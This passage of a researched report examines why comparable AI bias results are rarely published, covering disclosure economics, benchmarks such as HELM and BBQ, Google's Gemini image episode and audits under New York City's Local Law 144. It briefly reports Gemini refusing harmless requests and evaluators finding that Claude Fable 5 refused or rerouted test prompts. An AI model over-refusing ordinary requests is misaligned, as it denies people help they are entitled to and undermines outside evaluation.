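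Later experiments challenge part of this explanation. *People See Algorithms As More Sexist Than Humans* (Surdel, Bigman and Ferguson, 2022) reports four studies in which 1,252 participants thought an algorithm was more motivated by sexism than a person who did the same thing. Bigman worked on both projects, so the conflict isn't simply between rival teams. People's views may have changed as they heard more about biased AI, or the results may depend heavily on small differences in the stories.

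Neither project measured what people bought. An outrage score of 61 is still high, and a company would care more about losing a mildly annoyed customer than about angering someone who would never have bought its product.

### Share prices and warnings to investors

Event studies estimate how investors react to news. They compare a share's return on the day with the return that its past relationship with the market would predict:

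abnormal return = actual return − (a + b × market return)

Here a is the share's usual return when the market doesn't move, and b is how strongly the share usually moves with the market. If a is zero, b is 1.2 and the market falls 1%, the predicted return is −1.2%. A share that fell 3% that day would have an abnormal return of −1.8%.

In an undergraduate thesis, *The Ethics of Biased Artificial Intelligence*, Chinchankar (2022) applied this method to news of Amazon's biased hiring tool, the Apple Card complaints, and Google's dismissal of Gebru, who was by then one of its AI ethics researchers. The first two had no significant effect on returns over two days. The third coincided with an abnormal return of −1.46%, but much of that loss disappeared the next day.

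Each figure was an average for ten large technology companies, not just the one in the news. A 3% fall in one company's shares would lower a simple average of ten by only 0.3%, so the method could easily have missed it. The dismissal of a researcher is also different from the discovery of a biased product.

A larger study, *Are companies better off with AI?* (Song, Deng and Wang, 2024), did find that AI failures reduced companies' value. It examined 120 failures of AI services at listed companies, and the losses were larger for small firms and for recent failures. Fairness failures had a smaller effect than failures of accuracy, safety or privacy.

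*How artificial intelligence incidents affect banks and financial services firms?* (2024) reports a much larger average loss of 21.04%, but it covers only five American firms and AI incidents of all kinds. With so few firms, one firm's unrelated troubles could account for most of the result. For example, four losses of 5% and one of about 85% would produce the same average.

Microsoft warned investors in its 2018 annual report that flawed algorithms or biased data could expose it to legal liability and damage its brand, and other technology companies have since published similar warnings. Companies include these warnings partly to protect themselves from shareholders who might later complain that they weren't told of the risk. The warnings take almost no effort to write and don't commit a company to testing anything.

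### Google's withdrawal of Gemini's images of people

In February 2024 Google launched an image generator in its Gemini chatbot. Users soon posted pictures in which it had depicted white historical figures, including Nazis, as people of other races. About three weeks after the launch, Google stopped Gemini from generating images of people.

Raghavan (2024), in *Gemini image generation got it wrong. We'll do better*, apologised on Google's behalf and admitted that some images were "inaccurate or even offensive". Google had tried to prevent one kind of bias by adjusting the system to show a wide range of people, but this caused a scandal about another kind. According to Engadget's *Google explains why Gemini's image generation feature overcorrected for diversity*, Raghavan explained that the company had not allowed for requests where a range was clearly wrong. The model had also become too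 cautious and refused some harmless requests.

Public exposure had an unusually fast effect here because one absurd picture was enough to reveal the problem, and anyone could share it. Google had developed the model and ran the chatbot itself, so it couldn't blame a supplier. In a note to staff, reported by Michigan Public (2024), chief executive Sundar Pichai called the bias "completely unacceptable" and promised better testing and launch procedures. Google didn't begin letting users generate images of people again until August 2024, starting with paying customers.

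The effect on Google's share price is less clear. Fox Business' *Google loses $96B in value on Gemini fallout* reported that shares in Alphabet, Google's parent company, had fallen 5.4% since the pause, reducing its value by $96.9 billion. Another Fox Business headline, *Google parent company value plummets losing $70 billion after Gemini AI scandal*, gave a smaller figure. DP Tribune's copy of the first story, which has the same title, adds that the S&P 500, an index of large American companies, fell 0.3% over the same period. Subtracting the index's fall leaves a drop of about 5.1%, or $92 billion.

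That is still a large loss, but the subtraction doesn't remove the effect of other news about Alphabet. Investors may also have worried less about bias than about whether Google could compete in AI. If so, the loss would mainly give other companies a reason to test whether their products work, rather than to test them for bias.

### Criticism from both sides

Google would probably also have faced criticism if Gemini had shown only white men when users asked for pictures of doctors. When customers disagree about fairness, they also disagree about what a bias score should measure, so a seller can't escape criticism by choosing the model with the lowest score.

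Suppose 30% of a country's surgeons are women, and a builder's image tool draws 100 surgeons. Some customers will say the tool reinforces an existing inequality if 30 of them are women, and others will say it misrepresents the profession if 50 are. Changing the number will mostly exchange one group of critics for another. The dispute between the FTC and the states over bias corrections involves a similar disagreement, so both groups will probably have political support.

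Critics on both sides may object to the same hiring result for different reasons. Gaebler and colleagues found that several models rated Black and female candidates slightly higher than white and male ones. Some employers might welcome that as a counterweight to human bias, while others would consider it unlawful discrimination. A screener whose scores didn't change with the name on the CV would be easier to defend to both sides, although some critics would still object if fewer members of one group passed.

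Sellers can respond to this pressure by making a product less useful. A seller can avoid an embarrassing image at little cost by refusing every request that mentions race or by removing pictures of people, but customers with ordinary requests then lose a feature that worked for them. Letting business customers choose the settings moves some of the blame to them, and the builder then has to test more versions of its product.

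A bias test that counted only how often Gemini drew women and people of colour might have missed Google's mistake, because the model would have scored well. To catch it, testers would also have needed requests for particular historical people and places, where a varied group would be inaccurate, and harmless requests that the model should not refuse.

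## Why comparable bias results are seldom published

A builder choosing a model in late 2026 can find few bias results to compare, although a company with a good result could publish it to attract customers and answer critics. This is contrary to a well-known argument in economics that almost every seller would publish its results voluntarily, because buyers would assume the worst of any that kept quiet.

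### How silence is supposed to unravel

In *Quality Disclosure and Certification*, Dranove and Jin (2010) trace the argument to papers that Grossman and Milgrom published separately in 1981. Suppose four builders sell CV screeners that differ only in their impact ratios for women, which are 0.95, 0.85, 0.75 and 0.65. Each builder knows its own ratio. Employers prefer a higher ratio and know the four values, but they don't know which screener has which ratio.

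If nobody publishes, employers treat every screener as average, at 0.80. The builder with 0.95 loses most from this, so it publishes. Employers now know that the three silent builders average 0.75, so the builder with 0.85 publishes too. That lowers the average of the remaining two to 0.70. The builder with 0.75 benefited when employers assumed 0.80 but would lose if they assumed 0.70, so it also publishes. Employers can then work out that the last screener's ratio is 0.65, even though its builder has published nothing.

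The process depends more on buyers' suspicion than on competition between sellers. Even a monopolist would publish its results, because buyers would otherwise assume they were the worst possible. If the argument held for AI products, a law requiring companies to publish bias results would add costs without giving buyers any new information.

### Which conditions fail for bias

Dranove and Jin list eight conditions that the argument depends on, and several of them fail for demographic bias. For example, buyers must be able to rank products on a single, well-defined measure of quality. If one builder publishes an impact ratio for women and another publishes one for Black applicants, an employer can't tell whether either builder is hiding a bad result or just ran a different test.

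Publishing bias results also helps sales only if buyers want the same results. CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Silence is Safest* (2018) argues that a firm may do best to say nothing when it is unsure what its audience prefers. Employers disagree about hiring screeners that rate women slightly higher than men, so a company that published such a result for its screener could lose as many sales as it gained.

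The argument also depends on publishing being free. Suppose a builder earns $3,000 more profit for each 0.01 increase in the ratio employers assume its product has, and a test that employers would believe costs $40,000. The builder with 0.95 pays for the test, because raising employers' assumption from 0.80 to 0.95 earns it 15 × $3,000, or $45,000. Employers then assume 0.75 for the others. The builder with 0.85 would gain only 10 × $3,000, or $30,000, so it doesn't publish, and neither do the two below it. Jovanovic (1982), whom Dranove and Jin cite, showed that disclosure costs create this kind of cut-off, where only sellers with the best products disclose. He also showed that when cost is the only reason sellers don't disclose, forcing them all to do so is wasteful.

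Buyers must also know that a silent seller has a result to hide. According to *Certification Design with Common Values*, Dye showed in 1985 that low-quality sellers can hide among sellers who don't know their own quality. Imagine 80 builders, 20 at each of the four ratios, and suppose only half of each 20 have tested their screeners. The tested builders at 0.95 and 0.85 publish. The silent group then contains 40 untested builders, who average 0.80, along with 10 tested builders at 0.75 and 10 at 0.65. Its average is:

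(40 × 0.80 + 10 × 0.75 + 10 × 0.65) / 60 ≈ 0.77

A builder that knows its ratio is 0.75 does slightly better by not publishing it, and one at 0.65 does much better. AI products probably resemble this example more than the original one, since the fear of lawsuits gives a builder a believable reason for not testing. A law that made builders publish whatever results they had could backfire. Dranove and Jin cite two studies showing that such a duty can lead sellers to collect less information.

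A developer whose current model scores well may also worry that publishing the score will lead customers to expect one for the next model, which could do worse. Publishing can hurt a whole industry, too. Dranove and Jin give the example of cigarette makers, who were all reluctant to disclose the long-term harm of smoking even though some cigarettes were less harmful than others. A builder that advertised the least biased CV screener might likewise persuade some employers not to use a screener at all.

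Restaurants in Maricopa County, Arizona, didn't need to commission their own tests because the county inspected them using a simple common measure. From 2011, they could choose whether to post their hygiene grade, from A to D, online. In *Incomplete Disclosure*, Bederson, Jin and colleagues found that only 58% of subsequent inspections led to an online grade. Restaurants with worse results were generally less likely to post them, but among those with an A, the better ones posted less often. Bederson and colleagues think some of the best restaurants withheld their grades to signal that they didn't need them. A well-known developer might withhold a good bias result for the same reason, so a buyer can't safely assume that an unpublished result is bad.

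### Buyers who trust silence too much

Many buyers make the opposite mistake. Jin, Luca and Martin studied this with a laboratory game in *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?* (2021). A sender saw a secret number from 1 to 5 and chose whether to show it to a receiver, who then guessed it. The sender couldn't lie. Senders earned more when the guess was higher, and receivers earned more when it was more accurate.

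If receivers were as suspicious as the theory assumes, they would guess 1 whenever they saw nothing, and senders would reveal every number above 1. In the experiment, senders revealed high numbers but withheld low ones, and many receivers guessed too high when a number was withheld. If receivers guess 2 on average when they see nothing, for example, a sender with a 1 gains by hiding it and a sender with a 2 loses nothing by doing so.

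The senders seem to have understood this. How much they withheld depended strongly on how they expected receivers to react, and their expectations were accurate on average. The receivers' guesses matched what they said they believed about silent senders, but those beliefs were too generous when the receivers didn't get repeated feedback.

Employers seldom get that kind of feedback about the applicants they reject. Professional buyers might be more suspicious than people playing a game for small stakes, but the city that bought a chatbot without discussing wrong answers was evidently not more suspicious.

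### What a builder could compare in late 2026

Stanford University's test suite HELM has been one of the main sources of standardised results for language models. The original version tested 30 models from 12 organisations and measured both bias and fairness, according to systems-analysis.ru's *HELM Benchmark*. When Rakivnenko and colleagues wrote their 2024 comparison of embedders, HELM's most recently updated leaderboard no longer included bias. The AI company Hugging Face's leaderboard covered only open models, so it left out many that businesses buy. Developers' own reports were hard to compare because each developer tended to use different tests.

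HELM tested for bias again in November 2024, when Kaiyom, Ahmed and colleagues (2024) ran five safety tests on 24 models for *HELM Safety*. One was BBQ, the Bias Benchmark for Question Answering, which gives a model a short scene and a multiple-choice question. In one scene, a Christian and a Muslim both flee after a bomb explodes, and the question is who probably planted it. The scene doesn't contain enough information to tell, so the right answer is "I don't know". Other versions of the questions add the missing information to check that the model uses it. A later version of the HELM Safety leaderboard had BBQ results for 81 models, according to AIMS's *BBQ*, an entry in a Stanford database of AI tests.

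HELM stopped adding new results to its leaderboards on June 1, 2026. Under its *Maintenance Mode Policy*, volunteers keep the software running as best they can and may add well-known models to it. A builder can therefore still run BBQ on a newer model but can't look up that model's score on HELM's leaderboard.

Developers publish some results themselves. Anthropic's *System Card* for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 (September 1, 2026) has sections on political even-handedness, the BBQ bias benchmark and election integrity, as do its cards for Claude Sonnet 5 and Claude Opus 4.8. A builder choosing among Anthropic's models can therefore start from a common set of tests, though none of them covers hiring decisions.

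Comparing Anthropic with another developer is harder. OpenAI's card for GPT-5.5 includes a section on first-person fairness, but that result can't be converted into a BBQ score. Any figures for other developers' models in Anthropic's card generally come from those developers' own reports or from public leaderboards, so a comparison is usually possible only if someone else has run the same test.

Even a shared test doesn't guarantee comparable scores. HELM reports BBQ mainly as accuracy, while the test's creators also defined a bias score. For questions with too little information, this score equals the share of answers that follow a stereotype minus the share that go against it. Suppose two models each answer 100 such questions:

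| | "I don't know" (correct) | Follows the stereotype | Goes against it | Accuracy | Bias score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model X | 90 | 9 | 1 | 90% | 0.08 |
| Model Y | 80 | 10 | 10 | 80% | 0.00 |

Model X looks better on accuracy and model Y on bias, so each developer could truthfully report the figure on which its model does better. Testers can also ask the questions in different ways. AIMS notes that HELM's version of BBQ forces the model to pick an option and differs from the original evaluation, so a developer's own BBQ score might not match HELM's for the same model.

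BBQ may also be too easy to separate the best models. AIMS lists it as saturated, which *When AI Benchmarks Plateau* (Akhtar and Reuel, 2026) defines as no longer distinguishing the top performers. On the 999 BBQ questions in AIMS, a model that scores 95% has a margin of error of about 1.4 percentage points, so a rival that scores 96% might not be better.

No independent body seems to publish a current bias comparison that covers both language models and embedders. HELM Safety includes no embedders, and BBQ wouldn't work on them because they can't answer questions. To compare the two kinds of model, testers would need a task that both can do, such as shortlisting the same CVs for the same jobs.

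Outside testers also can't always be sure which model they are testing. According to *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, an article from DeepLearning.AI, several organisations reported in 2026 that they couldn't fully evaluate Claude Fable 5 because it refused some of their prompts or passed them to the less capable Claude Opus 4.8. A score could therefore reflect a mixture of two models. Anthropic aims these safeguards at areas such as biology and cybersecurity, so a test with ordinary CVs would probably trigger them less often.

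### Choosing which test to publish

A developer that wants to publish a bias result can choose from many tests. Kaiyom and colleagues cite a survey that counted 102 safety benchmarks published since 2018, of which researchers and developers had used only 12 to evaluate leading models as of March 2024.

A developer can make an ordinary model look good just by choosing which test results to publish. Suppose it runs five unrelated bias tests on its own model and nine rivals, and luck decides the order in each. Its model has a 20% chance of finishing in the top two on any one test, but a 67% chance (1 − 0.8⁵) of doing so at least once. The developer could then publish only that result. Real tests are seldom completely unrelated, but Lum and colleagues found almost no correlation between models' gender bias in bedtime stories and in user profiles.

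Credit ratings have the same weakness. Dranove and Jin describe research by Skreta and Veldkamp (2009) on companies that collect several ratings and publish only the ones they like. The published ratings are too favourable on average even if every rating agency is unbiased.

A developer can also write its own test. Anthropic's *Measuring political bias in Claude* (2025) introduced a new automated measure of political even-handedness and reported results for six models, including some from competitors. Anthropic published the results even though Gemini 2.5 Pro and Grok 4 scored slightly higher than its own models. But a developer that uses its own definition of even-handedness can also train its models to meet it, and a competitor with a different definition may get a different ranking.

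HireVue's audit shows how much a favourable announcement can leave out. In January 2021 the company publicised an outside audit and reported that its assessments worked as advertised on fairness and bias. The audit covered its ready-made assessments for people early in their careers, which were only part of what it sold. The auditor, a consultancy called ORCAA, assessed HireVue's documentation and interviewed people inside and outside the company, according to *Who Audits the Auditors?*

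Interviews can reveal a group that nobody thought to test, but they don't produce selection rates that an employer could compare with another vendor's. HireVue's non-disclosure agreement would also stop an employer that read the report from publishing a comparison with a competitor such as pymetrics.

The unravelling argument assumes that sellers reveal facts that buyers can check. HireVue published its audit's conclusion but showed the evidence only to people who signed an agreement. It still attracted more criticism than companies that had commissioned no audit, which may have taught its competitors to keep quiet.

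### Why nobody pays for a comparison

A short test like BBQ is cheap to run. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) lists prices of $8 per million input tokens and $40 per million output tokens (a token is a short piece of text). At those prices, a thousand 150-token questions with ten-token answers would cost about $1.60. Most of the cost of a useful comparison comes from writing realistic cases, checking them and repeating the work for new models. Fable 5.2 came out only 69 days after the date on the system card for Fable 5.1.

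Suppose it costs $100,000 a year to keep a good comparison of 20 models up to date, and the comparison is worth $1,500 a year to each of 200 builders. Together they would gain $300,000, three times the cost, but no builder would fund the comparison alone. Each would also rather let the others pay, because it could read the published results for free. Economists call this the free-rider problem.

Selling the results by subscription would solve only part of the problem. At $1,000 each, the publisher would need 100 subscribers, or half of all the builders. The rest could learn the main result by noticing which model the subscribers switched to. Dranove and Jin make a similar point about restaurant guides, since a diner can look for a long queue instead of buying the guide. A magazine like *Consumer Reports* can spread its costs over many readers, but far fewer companies choose a language model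 for a hiring tool.

A builder that pays for its own comparison also has a reason to keep it private. If it finds a less biased model, publishing the result would help its competitors switch to the same model.

The tester could charge the model developers instead. Bond-rating agencies charge the companies they rate, and Dranove and Jin explain that this gives the agencies a motive to be generous, because a company that expects a poor rating can hire another agency. A developer that expected a poor bias score could decline to take part.

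Sponsors sometimes pay for public comparisons. The website 4o4-ai reports that Stanford produced a HELM leaderboard for long documents with the luxury-goods company LVMH, using money from an industry programme. Many businesses want a model that can read long documents, so they gain directly from such a test. Rejected job applicants would gain most from a comparison of hiring bias, but they cannot sponsor one.

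A government can pay for testing with taxes, as the United States did for the National Institute of Standards and Technology's face-recognition tests. But public money helps builders only if the results identify the models. Kaiyom and colleagues note that Britain's AI Safety Institute published evaluations of five language models without naming them.

### When people avoid learning about discrimination

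Even a free comparison would have little effect if the people choosing a model preferred not to read it. *Preference for Explainable AI* (Chan, 2026) tested whether people avoid this kind of information when it could cost them money. Participants acted as loan officers and decided on real $10,000 loans from a private American lender, helped by an AI system that predicted the risk of default.

According to the trial's registration, *Preference for Explainable AI Experiment* (2025), each participant chose whether the lender should approve both of two loans or only one. Chan randomly assigned some participants to earn more if borrowers repaid, while the others' pay didn't depend on repayment. Participants could look at the AI system's predictions and explanations of what produced them.

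Some explanations revealed that the system had penalised borrowers for being female or non-white. Participants who saw this were more likely to override its recommendation, even though following it would have made the most profit. Participants whose bonuses depended on repayment still wanted the predictions but avoided the explanations. This suggests that they wanted to profit from the system without confronting how it treated people.

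Participants probably avoided the explanations partly because they might learn about discrimination, since the avoidance faded when Chan presented the explanations as purely financial or hid the borrowers' demographic details. If participants had just found the explanations tedious or confusing, they would likely have avoided them in those cases too.

A wish to avoid bad news explained only part of the neglect. In a secondary experiment, people undervalued explanations even when combining them with private information would have made their decisions more accurate. Some builders may likewise skip a bias test because they don't see how it would help them choose a better model.

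Chan studied individuals making loan decisions, whereas in a company choosing a model, lawyers and managers may disagree about what they want to know. The result still gives a company a reason to let someone who isn't rewarded for selling the product decide whether to run a bias test. A compliance officer on a fixed salary has less to lose from a bad result than a product manager whose bonus depends on an early launch, and who therefore has a motive to avoid the test.

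## New York City's audit requirement as a test of a market in audits

Since July 2023, New York City has barred employers from using certain automated hiring tools unless the tools have had a bias audit within the past year. Employers must also post a summary of the results, whereas few companies publish such audits voluntarily. The City of New York's *Local Law 144 of 2021* (2021) defines a bias audit as "an impartial evaluation by an independent auditor" that tests, at a minimum, for disparate impact.

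The law relies more on a market than on inspectors. Groves and colleagues (2024) explain in *Auditing Work* that the law's supporters expected published audits to help applicants make better-informed choices, which would push employers and vendors towards fairer tools. Supporters also expected a new industry of auditors to spread good practice. The law seems to remove some of the obstacles to voluntary disclosure, since every employer it covers must test every year and report the same measure.

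### Which employers need an audit

The law covers screening and final hiring decisions for jobs based at an office in the city, including part-time jobs and remote jobs attached to one. It applies only if the tool uses machine learning or a similar technique to produce something like a score, a ranking or a recommendation, and the employer relies heavily on that output. The NYC Department of Consumer and Worker Protection's *Notice of Adoption of Final Rule* (2023) counts reliance as heavy if the employer uses the output alone, gives it more weight than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule other evidence, including a person's judgement.

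The law doesn't apply if an employer gives a CV score 40% of the weight in a decision and an interview 60%, but it does if the employer gives the same score 40% and three other criteria 20% each. Two employers can therefore use the same biased tool while only one needs an audit.

According to the NYC Department of Consumer and Worker Protection's *Automated Employment Decision Tools* (2023), a list of questions and answers for employers, the law does not require an audit for a tool that searches a bank of CVs or invites people to apply. An embedder could pick 50 people out of a database for a recruiter to contact, and this law would not protect the people it passed over. The employer would need an audit only if it relied on the same embedder to rank people who had already applied.

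Groves and colleagues blame industry lobbying for narrowing the definition of covered tools so far that most companies considered theirs exempt. They also read the 46 public comments on the last draft of the rules. Seven came from software developers, six from employment law firms and 13 from civil-society groups, but labour organisations were poorly represented.

### What the auditor calculates

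Employers must make sure that the hiring software they use has been audited. Vendors have no such duty, partly because many are based outside the city's jurisdiction, but a vendor may hire an auditor and let its customers all use the same report. The law therefore affects vendors only through employers who ask for an audit before they buy.

Auditors calculate impact ratios by sex, by race or ethnicity, and for combinations of the two, such as Asian women. They don't have to examine age or disability. They may leave out the ratio for any group that makes up less than 2% of the data, but must still report the group's size and rate. The posted summary must also state how many of the people assessed by the tool are of unknown sex or race.

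If a tool selects people, the impact ratio compares the selection rates of different groups. If it only scores them, the ratio compares "scoring rates", the share of each group that scores above the median of all applicants. This comparison can miss bias at the top of the list. Suppose a tool scores 100 men and 100 women, and 50 of each score above the median. The impact ratio is 1.00. But if the employer interviews only the top 20, and they are 15 men and 5 women, women's selection rate is a third of men's.

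Under this law, an employer can post its audit results and keep using the tool, however bad the results are. In one of the city's worked examples, a tool that scores "culture fit" gives high scores to 64.2% of Hispanic applicants and 37.5% of white applicants, an impact ratio of 0.58. The ratio for Asian women is 0.33 when they are compared with the highest-scoring combinations of race and sex.

Other laws against discrimination still apply, and *Null Compliance* (Wright et al., 2024) points out that no federal body has promised to protect employers who publish audits under a local law. One regulator is therefore pressing employers to reveal figures that another could use against them.

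### Counting the audits that employers post

Five months after the law took effect, Wright and colleagues had 155 students act as job seekers and search the websites of 391 employers. The students found audit reports from 18 employers (5%) and notices telling applicants about an automated tool from 13 (3%).

The study can't show whether the roughly 95% of employers without a posted report were breaking the law. Such an employer might not use an automated tool, might give the tool's score too little weight for the law to apply, or might still be looking for an auditor. It might also have hidden the report on an obscure page of its website, or received a bad result and decided not to post it. Because only the employer knows which explanation is true, an outsider can confirm that some employers comply but can't identify any that don't. Wright and colleagues call this "null compliance". It also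 means that an applicant can't infer from a missing report that an employer is hiding a bad result.

The penalties may not be enough to persuade an employer to buy an audit. Fines run up to $1,500 per violation per day, so a single violation lasting all year could cost up to $547,500. Suppose an audit costs $20,000 a year. An employer that considered only money would buy one if it saw more than a 3.7% chance of paying that maximum fine ($20,000 / $547,500). If it also expected a poor result to add $30,000 to its legal costs, the chance would have to exceed 9.1%. An employer that expects a poor result therefore has more reason to skip the audit than one that expects a good result.

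In a longer search, described in *Auditing the Audits*, Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues found more reports. They spent hundreds of hours over about 18 months looking for every audit published by early November 2024, and found 44 reports containing 116 audits, each covering one tool used for one position. The reports covered only about 2% of the Fortune 500, a list of the largest American companies by revenue. Only 13 of the 25 reports they found from 2023 had a successor in 2024. Some employers had also replaced the old report with the new one at the same web address, which erases the record of whether a tool improved.

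If six researchers needed hundreds of hours, ordinary applicants will seldom find these reports, let alone use them to choose between employers. An applicant who finds one has little to compare it with, because no law requires employers to publish the bias of their human recruiters. The employer doesn't have to offer a human alternative unless another law requires it, so the applicant's only other option may be not to apply.

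### What the published audits contain

In the reports that Wright and colleagues collected, 96% of the published ratios were above 0.8, the threshold in the four-fifths rule. Gerchick and colleagues found at least one ratio below 0.8 in 53% of audits. These findings are compatible because each audit contains many ratios. The city's example for a selection tool has 23, of which three are always 1.00 because they belong to the most-selected groups. If each of the other 20 had an independent 4% chance of falling below 0.8, about 56% of audits (1 − 0.96²⁰) would contain at least one low ratio.

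All of the low ratios came from comparisons by race or by race and sex together, and none from comparing men with women overall. In 41% of the sets of results with a low ratio, a non-white group's rate was less than four-fifths of a white group's. The rest showed no clear pattern, as one would expect if some low ratios came from small samples. These figures don't measure how biased hiring tools are in general, because employers with the worst results had the most reason not to publish them.

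Missing data could change many of the ratios. In 83% of audits, some applicants had not stated their race or sex, and in several audits the people left out far outnumbered those counted. Gerchick and colleagues worked out how much this could matter by supposing that all the missing applicants belonged to one group. If x applicants are missing, that group's true selection rate lies between two extremes:

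lowest rate = known selected / (known applicants + x)

highest rate = (known selected + x) / (known applicants + x)

Suppose a tool selects 45 of 100 Black applicants and 50% of white applicants. The impact ratio is 0.90. Another 50 applicants didn't state their race. If all 50 were Black and the tool rejected them all, the Black selection rate would be 45/150, or 30%, and the ratio would be 0.60. If the tool selected all 50 instead, the rate would be 95/150 and the ratio would be about 1.27.

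By this method, 70% of the published ratios could really be below 0.8. Gerchick and colleagues acknowledge that the method relies on an extreme assumption. When they assumed instead that the missing applicants had the same demographic mix as the rest, the figure fell to 28%. An auditor could narrow the range by guessing race from names and addresses, but the guesses would introduce new errors, and the city forbids audits based on inferred demographics.

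Readers can learn almost nothing about the tool from a few of the audits. Auditors may use invented "test data" when there are too few real applicants, and they did so in 16% of the reports. The city sets no standard for such data. Some auditors generated applicants' scores at random, which should produce impact ratios near 1.00 however biased the tool is. By definition, no impact ratio can exceed 1, but 54% of audits contained at least one that did, usually because the auditor had not used the highest-scoring group as the comparison.

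These audit reports would be of little use to a builder who wants to know which language model is less biased. The required summary doesn't name the model inside the tool, and in 62% of audits Gerchick and colleagues couldn't identify the job either. The law sets an annual deadline and doesn't mention model updates, so a tool's model can easily change before the next audit is due.

### How pooling employers can reverse a result

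An audit can combine the records of several employers that use the same tool, even if they hire for different kinds of job. An employer may rely on the combined audit if it contributed its own records or has never used the tool before. Pooling gives the auditor more applicants, but the total can point in the opposite direction from every part of it. Suppose two employers use the same screener:

| | Men selected | Women selected | Women's rate divided by men's |
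|---|---|---|---|
| Employer A | 50 of 100 (50%) | 160 of 400 (40%) | 0.80 |
| Employer B | 40 of 400 (10%) | 6 of 100 (6%) | 0.60 |
| Both together | 90 of 500 (18%) | 166 of 500 (33.2%) | 1.84 |

Women do worse than men at both employers but much better in the pooled figures, because most women applied to employer A, which accepts many people, and most men applied to employer B, which accepts few. Statisticians call this Simpson's paradox. The audit would report an impact ratio of 1.00 for women and 0.54 for men, and employer B could post the audit on its website even though its own ratio for women is 0.60.

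The auditor could avoid the reversal by calculating each employer's rates first and then averaging them, with equal weight because each employer has 500 applicants. The average rate is 30% for men and 23% for women, which gives women a ratio of 0.77. These averages describe the tool more accurately, but they still don't show that employer B has the bigger problem.

Real hiring data show that pooling can hide bias. *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (Bommasani, Bana and colleagues, 2026) uses records of about 4.2 million applications to 1,746 positions at 156 employers, all screened by pymetrics. The company's models scored applicants on how they played a set of online games and recommended some of them to the employer. Across all positions, the models recommended 52.5% of Black applicants and 58.3% of white applicants, an impact ratio of 0.90, which is above the four-fifths rule's threshold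 of 0.8.

The researchers then calculated a ratio for each position that had at least 30 applicants of known race. They counted adverse impact only if the ratio was below 0.8 and the difference was statistically significant after correcting for the number of positions tested. By that standard, 10.6% of positions disadvantaged Black applicants, and those positions received 25.9% of the applications that Black applicants submitted. For Asian applicants, the figures were 5.3% and 14.7%. Grouping the positions into broad occupations, such as sales or management, hid nearly all of this adverse impact again.

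*Your AI hiring tool passed its audit. That doesn't mean it's fair* (Dunham, 2026) quotes Bana's explanation that a model might select too many members of a group for warehouse jobs and too few for finance jobs, yet look balanced on average. The extra selections for warehouse jobs don't help the group's finance applicants.

The records run from 2018 to 2022, before the law took effect, and the models scored applicants on games, not CVs, so the exact percentages may not apply to a screener built on a language model. About 60% of applicants hadn't stated their race. But the arithmetic applies to any tool that several employers share. Bommasani and colleagues recommend that auditors measure each position separately, and note that the city's guidance doesn't address the difference between pooled and separate ratios. The city's worked example for a CV screener uses data that a vendor collected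 from several employers.

Separate ratios have drawbacks too. A small firm with 20 applicants a year can't learn much from its own records, and a vendor with a thousand positions will get some alarming ratios by chance. An auditor could address both problems by publishing the pooled figure with the number of positions that have a statistically significant gap, and by combining only similar jobs.

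Pooling can also lead readers to mistake one audit for several independent ones. Reports on HireVue's tools from the airline JetBlue, the bank Citizens, the drug company Pfizer and the retailer Burlington seem to include results from the same underlying analyses, according to Gerchick and colleagues.

### How the city enforces the law

The Department of Consumer and Worker Protection was an unlikely enforcer. Its commissioner at the time told the city council in *Testimony of Commissioner Vilda Vera Mayuga* (2025) that the department was not an expert in AI or discrimination and had received no new resources for the job. It mostly relied on complaints and received few.

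In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller, who audits public bodies, published a review of the department's first two years of enforcement. The Comptroller's staff phoned test complaints in to the city's 311 helpline, and 75% of the calls never reached the department, according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). One caller was told to complain to the employer accused of breaking the law.

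The Comptroller's staff also repeated the department's check of 32 companies. The department had found one problem, while the Comptroller's staff found at least 17 potential ones, involving the quality of the audits, the auditors' independence, the data and methods, and the way companies posted the results. Timko and Schmidt, in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*, explain that the 32 companies came from academic and civil-liberties lists of employers that had already published audits. The review therefore shows that the city missed potential problems even in reports it had checked, but it doesn't show how many employers failed to publish a required report.

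The department replied that it saw no evidence of widespread violations. It accepted 10 of the Comptroller's 13 recommendations in full and one in part, and promised to consult the city's technology office and review audits more carefully. But it refused to study why complaints were so rare, to set up a process for finding violations that no one had complained about, or to investigate all the potential violations in the review. The refusals matter most for employers that post nothing, because checking published audits more carefully won't catch them.

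Enforcement may have become stricter in 2026. Mayor Zohran Mamdani appointed Sam Levine, formerly head of consumer protection at the FTC, to run the Department of Consumer and Worker Protection (DCWP), and Gibson Dunn's *New York City DCWP Adopts Aggressive Enforcement Posture Under New Leadership* (2026) advised companies to reassess their compliance. WilmerHale's *Don’t Try This in New York City* (2026) reports that by November the department had more money, more staff and a new research and analytics division, and it advises clients to list their automated hiring tools. In a speech reported in The Chief's *As AI threatens workers, NYC moves towards regulation and protections* (2026), Levine emphasised enforcing existing laws.

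Many of the department's recent initiatives concern prices and subscriptions, so it isn't clear how much of the extra capacity will go to hiring tools. But even a modest effort could give employers a reason to buy audits. In the example above, an employer with nothing to hide should buy one once the chance of a maximum fine passes 3.7%.

### Auditors and the companies that pay them

The city's rule bars auditors who helped to develop, sell or use the tool, who work for the employer or vendor, or who have a significant financial interest in either. The employer or vendor can still choose the auditor and pay the fee, and the city keeps no list of approved auditors. An auditor who reports unfavorable results may lose the client to one who doesn't.

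The published reports are consistent with the worry that auditors favor the clients who pay them, but don't prove it. Almost all the 2024 reports that Gerchick and colleagues could compare with a 2023 report came from the same auditor as the earlier one, so a satisfied client can bring an auditor several years of fees. One auditor announced whether tools had "passed" its standards, even where most applicants' demographic data were missing. The researchers found no published case in which a tool had failed, but clients whose tools failed might not have published their reports.

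Three of the 11 auditors, Holistic AI, DCI Consulting Group and BABL AI, accounted for 56% of the reports. This concentration could strengthen or weaken their independence, because a large auditor can afford to lose one employer but not a big vendor whose tool many employers use. Auditors also have an interest in stricter enforcement. Timko and Schmidt wrote their account of the Comptroller's review for DCI's blog, which invites readers to contact the company about audits.

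Between July and December 2023, Groves and colleagues interviewed 16 experts and practitioners, who described these tensions. The interviewees disagreed widely about who counts as a legitimate auditor. Auditors also had great difficulty getting data from employers and vendors. An auditor who depends on the client for both the fee and the records is in a weak position to ask why some records are missing. The interviews took place in the law's first six months, so practices may since have changed, and not every auditor with a published report agreed to take part.

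### An experiment with pollution auditors

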